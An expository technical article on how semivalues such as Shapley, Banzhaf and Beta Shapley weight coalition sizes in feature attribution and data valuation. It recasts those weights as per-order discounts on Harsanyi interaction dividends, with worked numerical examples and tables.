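# Semivalue weights on coalition sizes as discounts on interaction orders in feature attribution

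## Splitting a prediction into the joint effects of feature groups

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. The model takes several features, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and smoking history, and returns a number, such as a risk score. An attribution method then gives each feature a score meant to express how much it contributed to that output. Many of these methods use rules from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. They treat the features as the people and the model's output as the proceeds. The best known of these rules is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It belongs to a larger family, the semivalues, which score a feature by averaging what it adds to groups of other features. Semivalues differ only in how much weight they put on groups of each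 size, and those weights determine how much credit a feature receives for effects it produces only in combination with other features.

Attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to mathematical choices that users rarely see, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. For a semivalue, the weights are one such choice, made after deciding what it means for a feature to be absent.

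### Removing a feature

A trained model normally needs a complete input, so computing its output from only age and blood pressure requires a rule for replacing the other features, such as smoking history. This removal rule defines the value function v. For any set S of features, called a coalition in game theory, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their actual values and the rule replaces all the others. If N is the set of all features, v(N) is the prediction itself, and v(∅) is the output when the rule replaces every feature. With n features there are 2^n coalitions, and computing a score requires the value of v for each coalition that the scoring formula uses.

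*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 explanation methods all simulate removing features. Some replace the removed features with zeros, some average the model's output over many replacement values, and some train a separate model for every subset of features. Among methods that average, Sarpong and Commey distinguish an interventional rule, which draws replacement values without regard to the remaining features, from a conditional rule, which draws only values consistent with them. The two rules agree in general only if the features are statistically independent.

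The interventional and conditional rules can give very different values for the same coalition. Suppose a model outputs its first feature, and the second feature is an exact copy of the first in all the data. Both features average 0, and both equal 4 in the input being explained. Under the interventional rule, v({2}) = 0 because the model doesn't use the second feature. Under the conditional rule, v({2}) = 4 because the first feature must be 4 whenever the second is. The conditional rule suits questions about the information a feature carries, and the interventional rule suits questions about what the model computes.

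Even a fixed replacement value has to be justified. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley benchmarks, warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, so choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the attribution. *Null importance* (2026) argues that the interpretation of a score of zero depends entirely on the value function.

### Marginal contributions and Harsanyi dividends

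Once v is in place, the basic measurement is the marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that does not contain it:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

The coalition that the feature joins is its context. A feature has 2^(n−1) possible contexts, and it may add a different amount to each.

*The Weighted Möbius Score* (Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) uses the words "not" and "bad" as an everyday example from sentiment analysis. In an illustration with invented numbers, a model outputs 0 with both words removed, −1 for "not" alone, −3 for "bad" alone and +1 for "not bad". "Bad" then contributes −3 in the empty context and +2 in the context that contains "not". Neither figure alone describes the word's effect, because part of that effect depends on the two words appearing together.

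Harsanyi dividends isolate that part. John Harsanyi introduced them in 1959, as Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, recounts, to describe what each coalition earns over and above the earnings of the smaller coalitions inside it. The dividend d(T) is the part of v that the features in T produce jointly and no smaller subset of them produces. One can compute it by starting from v(T) and subtracting the dividends of all smaller subsets, or directly:

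d(T) = Σ over R ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T|−|R|) v(R)

Here |T| is the number of features in T. Mathematicians know the same quantity as a Möbius coefficient. For two features the formula gives four dividends:

- d(∅) = v(∅)
- d({1}) = v({1}) − v(∅)
- d({2}) = v({2}) − v(∅)
- d({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

Adding the four lines cancels every term on the right except v({1,2}). In the sentiment example, the single words have dividends of −1 and −3, and the pair has a dividend of 1 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 5. These sum to +1, the model's output for the whole phrase.

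The same holds for any number of features: v(S) is the sum of d(T) over all T inside S. To check this, insert the formula for d(T) into that sum and collect the terms that contain a particular v(R). Their signs alternate as T grows from R to S, and by the binomial theorem they add up to (1 − 1)^(|S|−|R|), which is zero unless R = S. Only v(S) survives. The dividends are therefore a complete rewriting of the value function, with 2^n numbers in exchange for 2^n numbers and nothing lost. (Many game theorists set v(∅) to zero. Keeping it does no harm, because it cancels out of every marginal contribution.)

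The interaction order of T's dividend is the number of features in T, so a pair's dividend has order two. Order does not depend on algebraic degree. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld work through a polynomial with terms in x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. The squared terms go into the dividends of the single features, and the pair's dividend consists only of the x₁x₂ term.

That correspondence between dividends and terms holds when removing a feature means setting it to zero, but other removal rules can break it. Let the model be x₁x₂ and the input (2, 3). With zeros as replacements, the pair has a dividend of 6 and the single features have none. With ones as replacements, v takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, so the single features have dividends of 1 and 2, and the pair has a dividend of 2. Of the 6 that was a two-way effect, 3 is now credited to single features and 1 to v(∅), although the model is the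 same. In the earlier example of a copied feature, the conditional rule makes v equal 4 for either feature and 4 for both, so the pair has a dividend of 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4, even though the model reads only one input. Negative dividends of this kind reflect overlap in what the features contribute. A claim that a model has strong high-order interactions therefore depends on the removal rule as well as the model.

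Dividends also explain why marginal contributions vary from context to context. Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, writes the marginal contribution as

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = Σ over R ⊆ S of d(R ∪ {i})

When feature i joins a coalition S, the coalition gains exactly the dividends of the groups that contain i and whose other members are already in S. These always include i's single-feature dividend, but they include a k-way dividend involving i only if the other k − 1 features are all in S, which is rare when S is small.

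### Six features, two effects

In an extreme example, a model has six features, A to F, and v(∅) = 0. Feature A adds 1 to the output whatever else is present. Features B to F together add 6 if all five are present and nothing otherwise. A credit model would behave this way if it raised an applicant's score by one point for home ownership and by six points for meeting five conditions at once.

Of the 64 dividends in this example, two are non-zero:

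- d({A}) = 1
- d({B, C, D, E, F}) = 6

The dividends sum to v(N) = 7. The dividend of the set of all six features is zero because A and the group of five do not affect each other.

Feature B's marginal contribution depends on the context. In the context {C}, it is v({B, C}) − v({C}) = 0. In the full context {A, C, D, E, F}, it is 7 − 1 = 6. The complete count of B's contexts by size follows.

| Features in the context | Number of contexts | Contexts in which B adds 6 | Average contribution of B |
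|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Feature A contributes 1 in every context, so any weighted average gives it a score of 1. B's score can be anything from 0 to 6, depending on the weights. An average over contexts of three features or fewer gives B a score of 0 and ranks A first. Leave-one-out uses only the full context, comparing v(N) with the value after one feature is removed, and ranks B far ahead of A. The model, the input and the removal rule are the same in both cases, so the reversal comes entirely from the weights on the rows of the table.

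### The axioms, and the one that semivalues drop

Game theorists usually defend a choice of weights by stating the conditions that a scoring rule ought to meet. Four of them single out the Shapley value:

- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two value functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: relabelling the features relabels the scores and changes nothing else.
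- Dummy: a feature that adds the same amount c to every context has the score c.
- Efficiency: the scores of all features add up to v(N) − v(∅).

In the six-feature example, A is a dummy, so its score must be 1, and symmetry requires B through F to have equal scores. Efficiency requires the six scores to total 7. Leave-one-out meets the first three conditions but not efficiency, because it gives A a score of 1 and each of the other features a score of 6, for a total of 31.

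Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, worked out what remains when efficiency goes. Their reason was that a value need not be a scheme for fair division, where handing out the exact total is a natural demand. It may instead describe the prospects of having a certain role in a game. They kept linearity, symmetry and a condition that follows from the dummy axiom, and added that no feature may score below zero if v never falls when a feature joins. For a fixed set of n players, the rules that satisfy these conditions are exactly those of the form

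score of i = Σ over contexts S of p(|S|) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the weights p are non-negative, depend only on the size of the context, and sum to 1 over all contexts. These are the semivalues in the broad sense in which machine-learning papers use the word. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *Beta Shapley*, define them more loosely still, without the condition that rules out negative weights.

The axioms restrict how each dividend can be divided among the features. Linearity lets us score each dividend separately and add the results. The dummy axiom gives features outside T nothing from d(T). Symmetry gives the members of T equal fractions of d(T), and for a given n the fraction can depend only on how many members there are. These three axioms leave open only the fraction that each member of a k-way group receives. Efficiency requires this fraction to be 1/k, because the k members must share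 the whole dividend. According to Dehez, Harsanyi showed that this equal division gives the Shapley value. Without efficiency, other fractions are possible, and each set of size weights determines its own fractions.

### Training points as players

Much of the argument about which weights to use comes from the related problem of data valuation, where the players are training examples. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, describe 1,000 patients who each supply a medical history and a diagnosis, and ask how to compensate each patient for what their data added to a heart-disease classifier. A coalition S is a subset of the training data, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on S alone, typically its accuracy on held-out examples. A patient's marginal contribution is the accuracy gained by adding their record to S and retraining. Dividends are defined as before.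 If either of two duplicate records alone raises accuracy by two percentage points and the second then adds nothing, the pair has a dividend of −2 points. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) defines a data point's semivalue by the same weighted average of marginal contributions, using coalitions of data instead of features.

The formulas for data valuation and feature attribution match line by line, but v is computed differently. A learning algorithm can train on a smaller dataset, so data valuation needs no replacement values for missing points. Its results depend on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training set. Ghorbani and Zou consider this dependence desirable because a record can be more valuable for a logistic regression than for a neural network. In data valuation, a small context means a model trained on a few examples,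 whereas in feature attribution it means a trained model run on an input from which the removal rule has erased almost everything. A theorem that uses only the weighted average holds for both problems, but an argument that depends on how v behaves, such as how noisy it is at each coalition size, has to be made again for features, where the answer depends on the removal rule.

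## How weights on coalition sizes become discounts on interaction orders

A semivalue assigns a weight p(s) to each context of s features. In the six-feature example, these weights determined whether A or B ranked first, but the reason is hard to see from the weights alone because B adds something in only two of its 32 contexts. Rearranging the scoring formula expresses the same information more usefully, as the fraction γ(k) of a k-way dividend that each of the k members receives, where k is the interaction order. The sequence γ(1), γ(2), γ(3) and so on is the semivalue's discount schedule.

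### From contexts to dividends

A marginal contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the sum of the dividends of all groups made up of i and some set R of features from S, because the dividends of groups without i appear in both terms and cancel. Putting this into the scoring formula gives a double sum:

score of i = Σ over contexts S of p(|S|) · [Σ over R ⊆ S of d(R ∪ {i})]

As written, the sum runs through the contexts and lists the dividends that i collects in each. The order can be reversed. For each dividend, collect the weights of all the contexts in which it appears. The dividend d(R ∪ {i}) appears once for every context that contains R, so

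score of i = Σ over R of d(R ∪ {i}) · (total weight of the contexts that contain R)

The remaining task is to count those contexts. If the group R ∪ {i} has k members, R has k − 1. A context of size m that contains R needs another m − k + 1 features, and these must come from the n − k features outside the group. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, there are C(n − k, m − k + 1) such contexts, each with weight p(m). Their total weight depends on the group only through its size:

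γ(k) = Σ over m from k − 1 to n − 1 of C(n − k, m − k + 1) · p(m)

All the k-way dividends that involve i have the same factor, so they can be added up before multiplying. Their sum is the order total L_i(k), and the score becomes

score of i = Σ over k from 1 to n of γ(k) · L_i(k)

This is Theorem 3.1 in Fried, who credits the underlying characterisation to earlier work and claims only the dividend coordinates as new. The order totals in the formula depend on the model, the input and the removal rule, while the schedule depends only on the semivalue's size weights. Value functions with the same order totals therefore receive the same scores from every semivalue.

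The size weights are non-negative and sum to 1 over all contexts, so they can serve as the probabilities of drawing each context at random. Carreras and Puente (2017), in *A Note on Multinomial Probabilistic Values*, quote the game theorist Robert Weber's version of this idea, in which a player joins a random coalition and the score is the player's expected reward. Under this interpretation, feature i receives all of a k-way dividend if its k − 1 partners are all in the random context, and none of it otherwise. On average it receives the fraction γ(k), which is the probability that the context contains all k − 1 partners.

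This chance is especially easy to calculate for pairs. By symmetry, each of the n − 1 other features is equally likely to be present, so γ(2) is the average context size divided by n − 1. If a method's contexts contain half of the other features on average, each member of a pair receives half of the pair's dividend. The spread of context sizes around the average affects the discount only at order three and above.

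In the six-feature example, B has an effect only when C, D, E and F are all present. Two contexts meet this condition, {C, D, E, F} and {A, C, D, E, F}, so γ(5) = p(4) + p(5). The Shapley weights are p(s) = s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. For n = 6, p(4) = 1/30 and p(5) = 1/6, so γ(5) = 1/5. The Banzhaf value gives every context a weight of 1/32, so γ(5) = 2/32 = 1/16.

The translation also has a computational use. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) query a model on a sample of coalitions and fit a simpler proxy to the outputs. When the proxy is a linear regression with a term for each group of features, its coefficients are the proxy's dividends, and a score is their sum after discounting. Changing from Shapley to Banzhaf then requires no further calls to the model. However, how accurately these dividends describe the original model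 depends on how well the proxy fits it, and the number of coefficients grows rapidly with the interaction order.

### A schedule that does not depend on the number of features

So far the number of features has been fixed, and any non-negative size weights with the right total have been admissible. Now suppose someone adds a seventh column to data with six features, and the model ignores it. Under some rules, the scores of the original six features change, which is odd because the model doesn't use the new column. For example, a rule might use only contexts of exactly two features. A given partner is then present with probability 2/5 when there are six features and 2/6 when there are seven, so every pair's dividend loses a sixth of its credit.

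To prevent this, the weights for different numbers of features have to fit together. The new column splits each old context into two, one without the column and one with it, and the two weights must add up to the old one. If p_n(s) is the weight for n features, the requirement is

p_n(s) = p_(n+1)(s) + p_(n+1)(s + 1)

In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, a paper on explaining decision trees, Li, Yu and Low (2026) call this kind of requirement the consistency axiom. They reserve "semi-value" for rules that meet it and call the wider class probabilistic values. Some of the limits on discount schedules described below hold only for semivalues in this stricter sense.

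Dubey and colleagues defined a semivalue from the start as one rule for games of every finite size, and their main theorem describes all such rules. For each semivalue there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every n,

p(s) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of t^s (1 − t)^(n−1−s) dμ(t)

We generate a random context by drawing a number t from the distribution μ, called the mixing measure, and then including each of the other features independently with probability t. For a given t, a particular context of size s has probability t^s (1 − t)^(n−1−s), and the integral averages this probability over μ.

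One of the paper's two proofs derives μ from de Finetti's theorem. A rule that is defined for every n, and consistent across n, describes which features are present in an infinite sequence. Because the weights depend only on size, reordering the features changes no probability. De Finetti's theorem says that any infinite sequence of yes-or-no outcomes with this property behaves as if someone picked a coin at random and then tossed it repeatedly. The coin's bias is t, and μ is the distribution of t. The argument needs infinitely many features, so a rule for one fixed n may have no mixing measure.

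The schedule follows directly. Once t is fixed, each of the k − 1 partners is present independently with probability t, so all of them are present with probability t^(k−1). Averaging over t gives

γ(k) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of t^(k−1) dμ(t)

γ(k) is the (k − 1)th moment of μ. The counting formula gives the same result, because substituting the integral for p(m) and factoring out t^(k−1) leaves the binomial expansion of (t + 1 − t)^(n−k), which is 1.

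The share of an interaction's dividend that each member receives does not depend on the number of features in the model. Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto prove this in *Axiomatic characterizations of generalized values* for a broader class of rules that score groups as well as single players, and they list the coefficients for several of them. In the example, each member of the five-feature group receives a fifth of the group's dividend under Shapley and a sixteenth under Banzhaf, whether the model has six features or six hundred. These shares stay the same even though the weights on context sizes change greatly. With six hundred features, Banzhaf puts almost all its weight on contexts of between 250 and 350 features, while Shapley spreads its weight evenly over sizes from 0 to 599.

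### The schedules in closed form

Dubey and colleagues restate their theorem with arrival times, which makes most of the common schedules easy to work out. Feature i arrives at a time t drawn from μ, and each of the other features arrives at a time drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The features that arrive before i form its context. Feature i receives a k-way dividend if all its partners arrive before it.

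For the Shapley value, μ is uniform, so feature i arrives in the same way as every other feature. All orderings of the k group members are then equally likely, and i is last with probability 1/k. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) uses this form, in which a feature's Shapley value is the sum of the dividends that involve it, each divided by the size of its group.

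For the weighted Banzhaf value with parameter w, feature i always arrives at time w. Each partner has arrived by then with probability w, so γ(k) = w^(k−1). The ordinary Banzhaf value has w = 1/2, which gives γ(k) = 1/2^(k−1). When w = 1, all the other features are already present, so the rule is leave-one-out and γ(k) = 1 at every order. When w = 0, the feature arrives before all the others, so it scores v({i}) − v(∅) and gets no credit for any interaction.

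*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) gives each feature j its own probability of being present. A member's fraction of a dividend is then the product of its partners' probabilities, which reduces to w^(k−1) when they all equal w. The paper also shows that the weighted Banzhaf scores are the slopes in a least-squares regression that approximates v with a separate effect for each feature and no interactions, weighting each coalition's squared error by that coalition's probability.

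The Beta Shapley values let t follow a Beta distribution, and here the order of the parameters can mislead. Kwon and Zou write the density of t as proportional to

t^(β−1) (1 − t)^(α−1)

Statistics textbooks usually attach the first parameter to t and the second to 1 − t, so Kwon and Zou's Beta(4,1) is the textbook Beta(1,4). In their order a large α pushes t towards 0 and favours small contexts. The moments of this distribution are

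γ(k) = Π over r from 0 to k − 2 of (β + r)/(α + β + r)

For k = 1 the product is empty and equals 1. Kwon and Zou's own weight formula provides a check. After dividing out a factor of n that they include in their weights, it gives

p(s) = [β(β + 1)…(β + s − 1) · α(α + 1)…(α + n − s − 2)] / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)…(α + β + n − 2)]

In a model with exactly k features, i's marginal contribution includes the k-way dividend only in the full context, so γ(k) must equal p(k − 1) with n = k. Setting s = k − 1 and n = k removes the α factors from the numerator, which leaves the product above. With two features, p(0) = α/(α + β) and p(1) = β/(α + β). Beta(4,1) therefore gives the empty context a weight of 4/5 and each member of a pair 1/5 of the pair's dividend.

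Arrival times give short formulas for two of these values. Under Beta(4,1), feature i arrives at the earliest of four uniform random times. Its k − 1 partners have one time each, which makes k + 3 times in total, and i receives the dividend only if its four times are the last four. The probability of this is 1/C(k + 3, 4), or 24/[k(k + 1)(k + 2)(k + 3)]. Under Beta(1,4), feature i arrives at the latest of its four times, so it receives the dividend whenever the last of the k + 3 times is one of its own. This has probability 4/(k + 3).

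| Value | γ(k) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, or Beta(1,1) | 1/k | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2^(k−1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0020 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, w = 0.8 | 0.8^(k−1) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.410 | 0.134 |
| Beta(4,1) | 24/[k(k+1)(k+2)(k+3)] | 1 | 1/5 | 1/15 | 1/70 | 1/715 |
| Beta(1,4) | 4/(k+3) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.308 |
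| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every schedule starts at 1 because a feature always receives its full single-feature dividend. The schedules diverge quickly as groups grow. In a group of ten features, each member receives 1/10 of the group's dividend under Shapley and 1/512 under Banzhaf.

For large k, the Beta product is close to a constant times k^(−α), so Beta schedules fall as a power of k, and β affects only the constant. Weighted Banzhaf schedules with w below 1 fall geometrically, by the same factor at every step. They differ because t^(k−1) is tiny at high orders unless t is very close to 1. A Beta distribution always has some probability near 1, while a weighted Banzhaf value has all of its probability at w.

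Any weighted Banzhaf schedule with w below 1 therefore eventually falls below any Beta schedule, though sometimes only at high orders. Banzhaf's entries are larger than those of Beta(4,1) from pairs up to order 10 and smaller from order 11. With w = 0.8, weighted Banzhaf's entries are larger than Shapley's up to order 12, and they don't fall below those of Beta(4,1) until order 61. In a model whose interactions stop at order five, the entries for k = 2 to 5 matter much more than a schedule's limiting behaviour.

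The "discount" is the fraction of a group's dividend that one member receives. The group as a whole receives kγ(k) times the dividend, a multiple that can grow with k. For Beta(1,4), the multiple is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for a pair and about 3.1 for a ten-way group. Only the Shapley value makes it exactly 1 at every order. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), an article on interpreting machine-learning models, defines a different family of rules, the Harsanyi set, as those that always distribute the whole dividend but may divide it unequally among the members. Semivalues give each member an equal share, but the shares may add up to more or less than the dividend.

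### Reading the scores as curves

All of these schedules come from averaging powers of t, so they can share one picture. For a given feature, plot the weighted Banzhaf score against its parameter w:

score of i at w = L_i(1) + L_i(2)·w + L_i(3)·w² + … + L_i(n)·w^(n−1)

The curve is a polynomial whose coefficients are the order totals. Leave-one-out is its height at w = 1, and Banzhaf is its height at w = 1/2. The Shapley value is the area under the curve from 0 to 1, and a Beta Shapley value is a weighted area.

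In the six-feature example, A's curve is flat at 1. B has a single dividend of 6 at order five, so its curve is 6w⁴, which stays near zero over much of the range and then climbs steeply. The area under B's curve is 6/5, so B scores 1.2 under Shapley and ranks ahead of A. The curve's height at w = 0.5 is 6/16, so B scores 0.375 under Banzhaf and ranks behind A. The two curves cross where w⁴ = 1/6, at about w = 0.64, so a weighted Banzhaf value ranks B ahead of A exactly when its parameter is above that point. B scores 2.46 under weighted Banzhaf with w = 0.8, 3 under Beta(1,4) and 6 under leave-one-out, but only 0.09 under Beta(4,1).

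The reversal between Shapley and Banzhaf in this example occurs because Shapley gives more weight to contexts that are almost full, the only ones in which B adds anything. Both scores are exact, so estimation error plays no part, and the average context contains half of the other features under both methods.

A schedule can change the sign of a score as well as its rank. In the "not bad" example, the word "bad" has a dividend of −3 alone and shares a dividend of 5 with "not", so its score is −3 + 5γ(2). Shapley and Banzhaf both give −0.5, Beta(4,1) gives −2, and Beta(1,4) gives +1. The score is positive when γ(2) is above 0.6, which means that "not" is present in more than 60 per cent of the contexts.

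A steeper discount doesn't always lower the score, because dividends can be negative. Marichal and Mathonet use the example of a three-player majority vote, which carries over to a model that outputs 1 when at least two of three conditions hold. Each pair has a dividend of 1. The pairs add up to 3, but all three conditions together still give an output of 1, so the triple has a dividend of −2. Each condition belongs to two pairs and one triple, so its score is 2γ(2) − 2γ(3), which is 1/3 under Shapley and 1/2 under Banzhaf. Banzhaf gives the higher score because it discounts the negative triple more heavily. Leave-one-out, which counts every interaction in full, gives 0 to all three conditions because the output stays at 1 when any one of them is removed. A method without discounts can therefore miss a group of features on which the prediction entirely depends.

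The curve can also be used to compute one value from others. Carreras and Puente recall an earlier result that, for n features, any n different weighted Banzhaf values determine all the semivalues by linear combination. The curve is a polynomial with n coefficients, so n heights determine it, and the coefficients then give the score under any schedule. Heidari and colleagues use a related polynomial to compute Shapley values from few evaluations, after replacing the model with a surrogate of a suitable form. But recovering coefficients from heights can be numerically unstable. Li and colleagues found that Linear TreeShap, an earlier algorithm that relies on the kind of matrix used in this recovery, could have errors up to 10^15 times larger than those of their own method.

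It is safer to compute the area directly from a few well-chosen heights. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) do this for ensembles of decision trees in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*. They use Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, which here means evaluating weighted Banzhaf values at eight fixed parameters and combining them with fixed weights. Their CPU code has replaced the earlier Shapley algorithm in the code base of XGBoost, a popular library for tree ensembles.

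The method replaces the uniform mixing measure with a distribution on eight points. Gauss–Legendre quadrature with eight points is exact for polynomials up to degree 15, so the resulting schedule equals 1/k exactly up to order 16 and approximates it beyond that. Under the paper's removal rule, a tree has no dividends of order higher than the number of distinct features on its longest path. That number was 14 in one of the paper's larger test models, so eight points would give the exact Shapley values apart from rounding. In the paper's experiments, eight points were also enough to reach the limits of ordinary numerical precision in deep trees.

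### Which schedules are possible

Someone with a view about how interactions should count might prefer to start from a schedule and work back to the weights. Fried proves that the map from size weights to schedules is one-to-one, so a schedule for n features determines the weights completely. The formula for recovering them is

p(s) = Σ over j from 0 to n − 1 − s of (−1)^j · C(n − 1 − s, j) · γ(s + 1 + j)

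The discount schedule gives the probability that a random context contains a given set of s features, possibly along with others. The weight p(s) is the probability that the context is exactly that set. We can therefore recover the weights from the schedule by inclusion–exclusion, the usual method of correcting for overlaps.

A schedule is possible for n features if it starts at γ(1) = 1 and the formula gives no negative weights. The first of these conditions is the same as requiring the weights to sum to 1 over all contexts. The second is more restrictive than it looks. With three features, it requires that

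- γ(3) ≥ 0
- γ(2) − γ(3) ≥ 0
- 1 − 2γ(2) + γ(3) ≥ 0

The middle line rules out a schedule that rises from pairs to triples, and the same holds at every order and for any number of features. A context that contains k given partners also contains the first k − 1 of them, so the chance that all k are present can't exceed the chance that the first k − 1 are. An average of marginal contributions with non-negative weights therefore can't give a feature a larger fraction of a triple's dividend than of a pair's. Leave-one-out comes closest, because it keeps the fraction at 1 at every order. It is also the only rule that gives a feature the full dividend of a pair, since γ(2) = 1 means that every partner is always present.

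Rising schedules are possible under Kwon and Zou's looser definition, which allows negative weights. With two features, the schedule γ(1) = 1, γ(2) = 2 requires p(0) = −1 and p(1) = 2. Suppose either feature alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding the other leaves it at 1. Each feature then scores −1·1 + 2·0 = −1, although neither ever lowers the output. Dubey and colleagues ruled out such scores by requiring that no feature score below zero if adding a feature never lowers v.

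The last of the three conditions limits how abruptly a schedule can drop. The expression γ(k) − 2γ(k + 1) + γ(k + 2) is the probability that the context contains k − 1 given partners and lacks two other given features. This probability can't be negative, so each drop in the schedule is at most as large as the one before. A schedule therefore can't count single features and pairs in full and ignore everything else, because 1, 1, 0 would give 1 − 2 + 0 = −1.

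A weighting that ignores all interactions above pairs must also discount pairs heavily. If triples get zero weight, no context can contain two or more features, so the average context size is at most 1 and γ(2) is at most 1/(n − 1). With 101 features, each member of a pair would receive at most a hundredth of the pair's dividend. A semivalue in the strict sense has to work for every n, so the bound forces γ(2) to zero. Counting pairs in full and nothing beyond them requires reporting the dividends directly or using some other rule outside this family.

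For semivalues in the strict sense there is a further limit, which comes from the mixing measure. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The function t^(k−1) is convex on the interval from 0 to 1, and the average of t is γ(2). Therefore

γ(k) ≥ γ(2)^(k−1)

For k of three or more, the two sides are equal only if t is constant, which gives the weighted Banzhaf value with w = γ(2). The weighted Banzhaf value therefore discounts interactions among three or more features more steeply than any other semivalue with the same γ(2). In the table, for example, weighted Banzhaf with w = 0.8 and Beta(1,4) both give each member of a pair 0.8 of the pair's dividend, but at order ten each member's share is 0.134 and 0.308, respectively.

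γ(k) also has an upper limit of γ(2), because t^(k−1) is never larger than t for k ≥ 2. A schedule reaches this limit at every order if t is always 0 or 1, which makes the semivalue a weighted average of leave-one-out and the feature's effect on its own. When γ(2) = 1/2, each member's fraction of a five-way dividend can be anything from 1/16, under Banzhaf, to 1/2, with Shapley's 1/5 in between. B's score in the six-feature example can then range from 0.375 to 3, so setting γ(2) = 1/2 doesn't determine whether A or B ranks first.

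The lower limit depends on using one rule for all n. With six features, a symmetric probabilistic value can put half of its weight on contexts of two features and half on contexts of three. The average context has 2.5 of the five other features, so γ(2) is again 1/2. But no context contains four partners, so γ(5) is 0, below Banzhaf's 1/16, and B would receive nothing. Such a rule can discount high orders more steeply than any semivalue with the same discount on pairs, but its scores may change when someone adds an irrelevant column.

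Shapley and Banzhaf both have γ(1) = 1 and γ(2) = 1/2, as does every Beta(α, α), because its mixing measure is symmetric about 1/2. These methods therefore give identical scores whenever v has no dividends above order two. On a model with only pairwise interactions, under a removal rule that creates no higher-order ones, their estimated scores can differ only through estimation error. Shapley and Banzhaf first differ on triples, where Shapley gives each member a third of the dividend and Banzhaf gives a quarter.

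## The case for paying out every interaction in full: the Shapley value

Under the Banzhaf value, each feature in a triple receives a quarter of the triple's dividend, so the remaining quarter is left unassigned. Defenders of the Shapley value consider this a defect because they want an explanation to account for the whole change in output from v(∅) to v(N), including the parts that features produce together.

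Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, were early to explain single predictions this way. Lundberg and Lee, in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), describe the Shapley value as a way to distribute total gains among players who all collaborate. The description suits a prediction, which the model makes with every feature in place. A year later, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), they proposed SHAP, now among the most popular attribution methods. They treat an explanation as a model in its own right, one that adds up a term for each feature. If that simple model returns 3 for an input on which the original returns 7, it is a poor account of the prediction. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, write the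 requirement with the baseline as an intercept:

v(∅) + sum of the scores = v(N)

The Shapley value satisfies the efficiency axiom, so a reader can start at the baseline and add the scores one by one to reach the prediction.

### What each group receives

The members of a k-way group together receive k·γ(k) times its dividend. If D(k) is the sum of all k-way dividends in the model, the scores of all features add up to

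Σ over k from 1 to n of k·γ(k)·D(k)

The true total, v(N) − v(∅), is the same sum without the factor k·γ(k). The two totals agree for every value function only if k·γ(k) = 1 at every order, that is, γ(k) = 1/k. A schedule credits the group with only part of its interaction where k·γ(k) is below 1, and with more than all of it where k·γ(k) is above 1. The table lists k·γ(k) for several values, along with the total of their scores in the six-feature example, where the true total is 7.

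| Value | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | Total in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.313 | 0.020 | 2.875 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, w = 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.92 | 2.05 | 1.34 | 13.29 |
| Beta(4,1) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.071 | 0.014 | 1.43 |
| Beta(1,4) | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.08 | 16 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 31 |

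The Banzhaf value distributes k/2^(k−1) times the dividend of a group of k features, so it distributes a pair's dividend exactly once and only part of the dividend of any larger group. Leave-one-out credits the full dividend to each member, so it counts the dividend k times. Weighted Banzhaf with w = 0.8 distributes more than the full dividend for groups of two to twelve features and less for larger groups.

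Discounting a negative dividend can make the total attribution too large. In the three-condition majority vote, the Banzhaf value counts the pairs' total dividend of 3 in full but only three quarters of the triple's −2, so the attributions sum to 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, while the output is 1.

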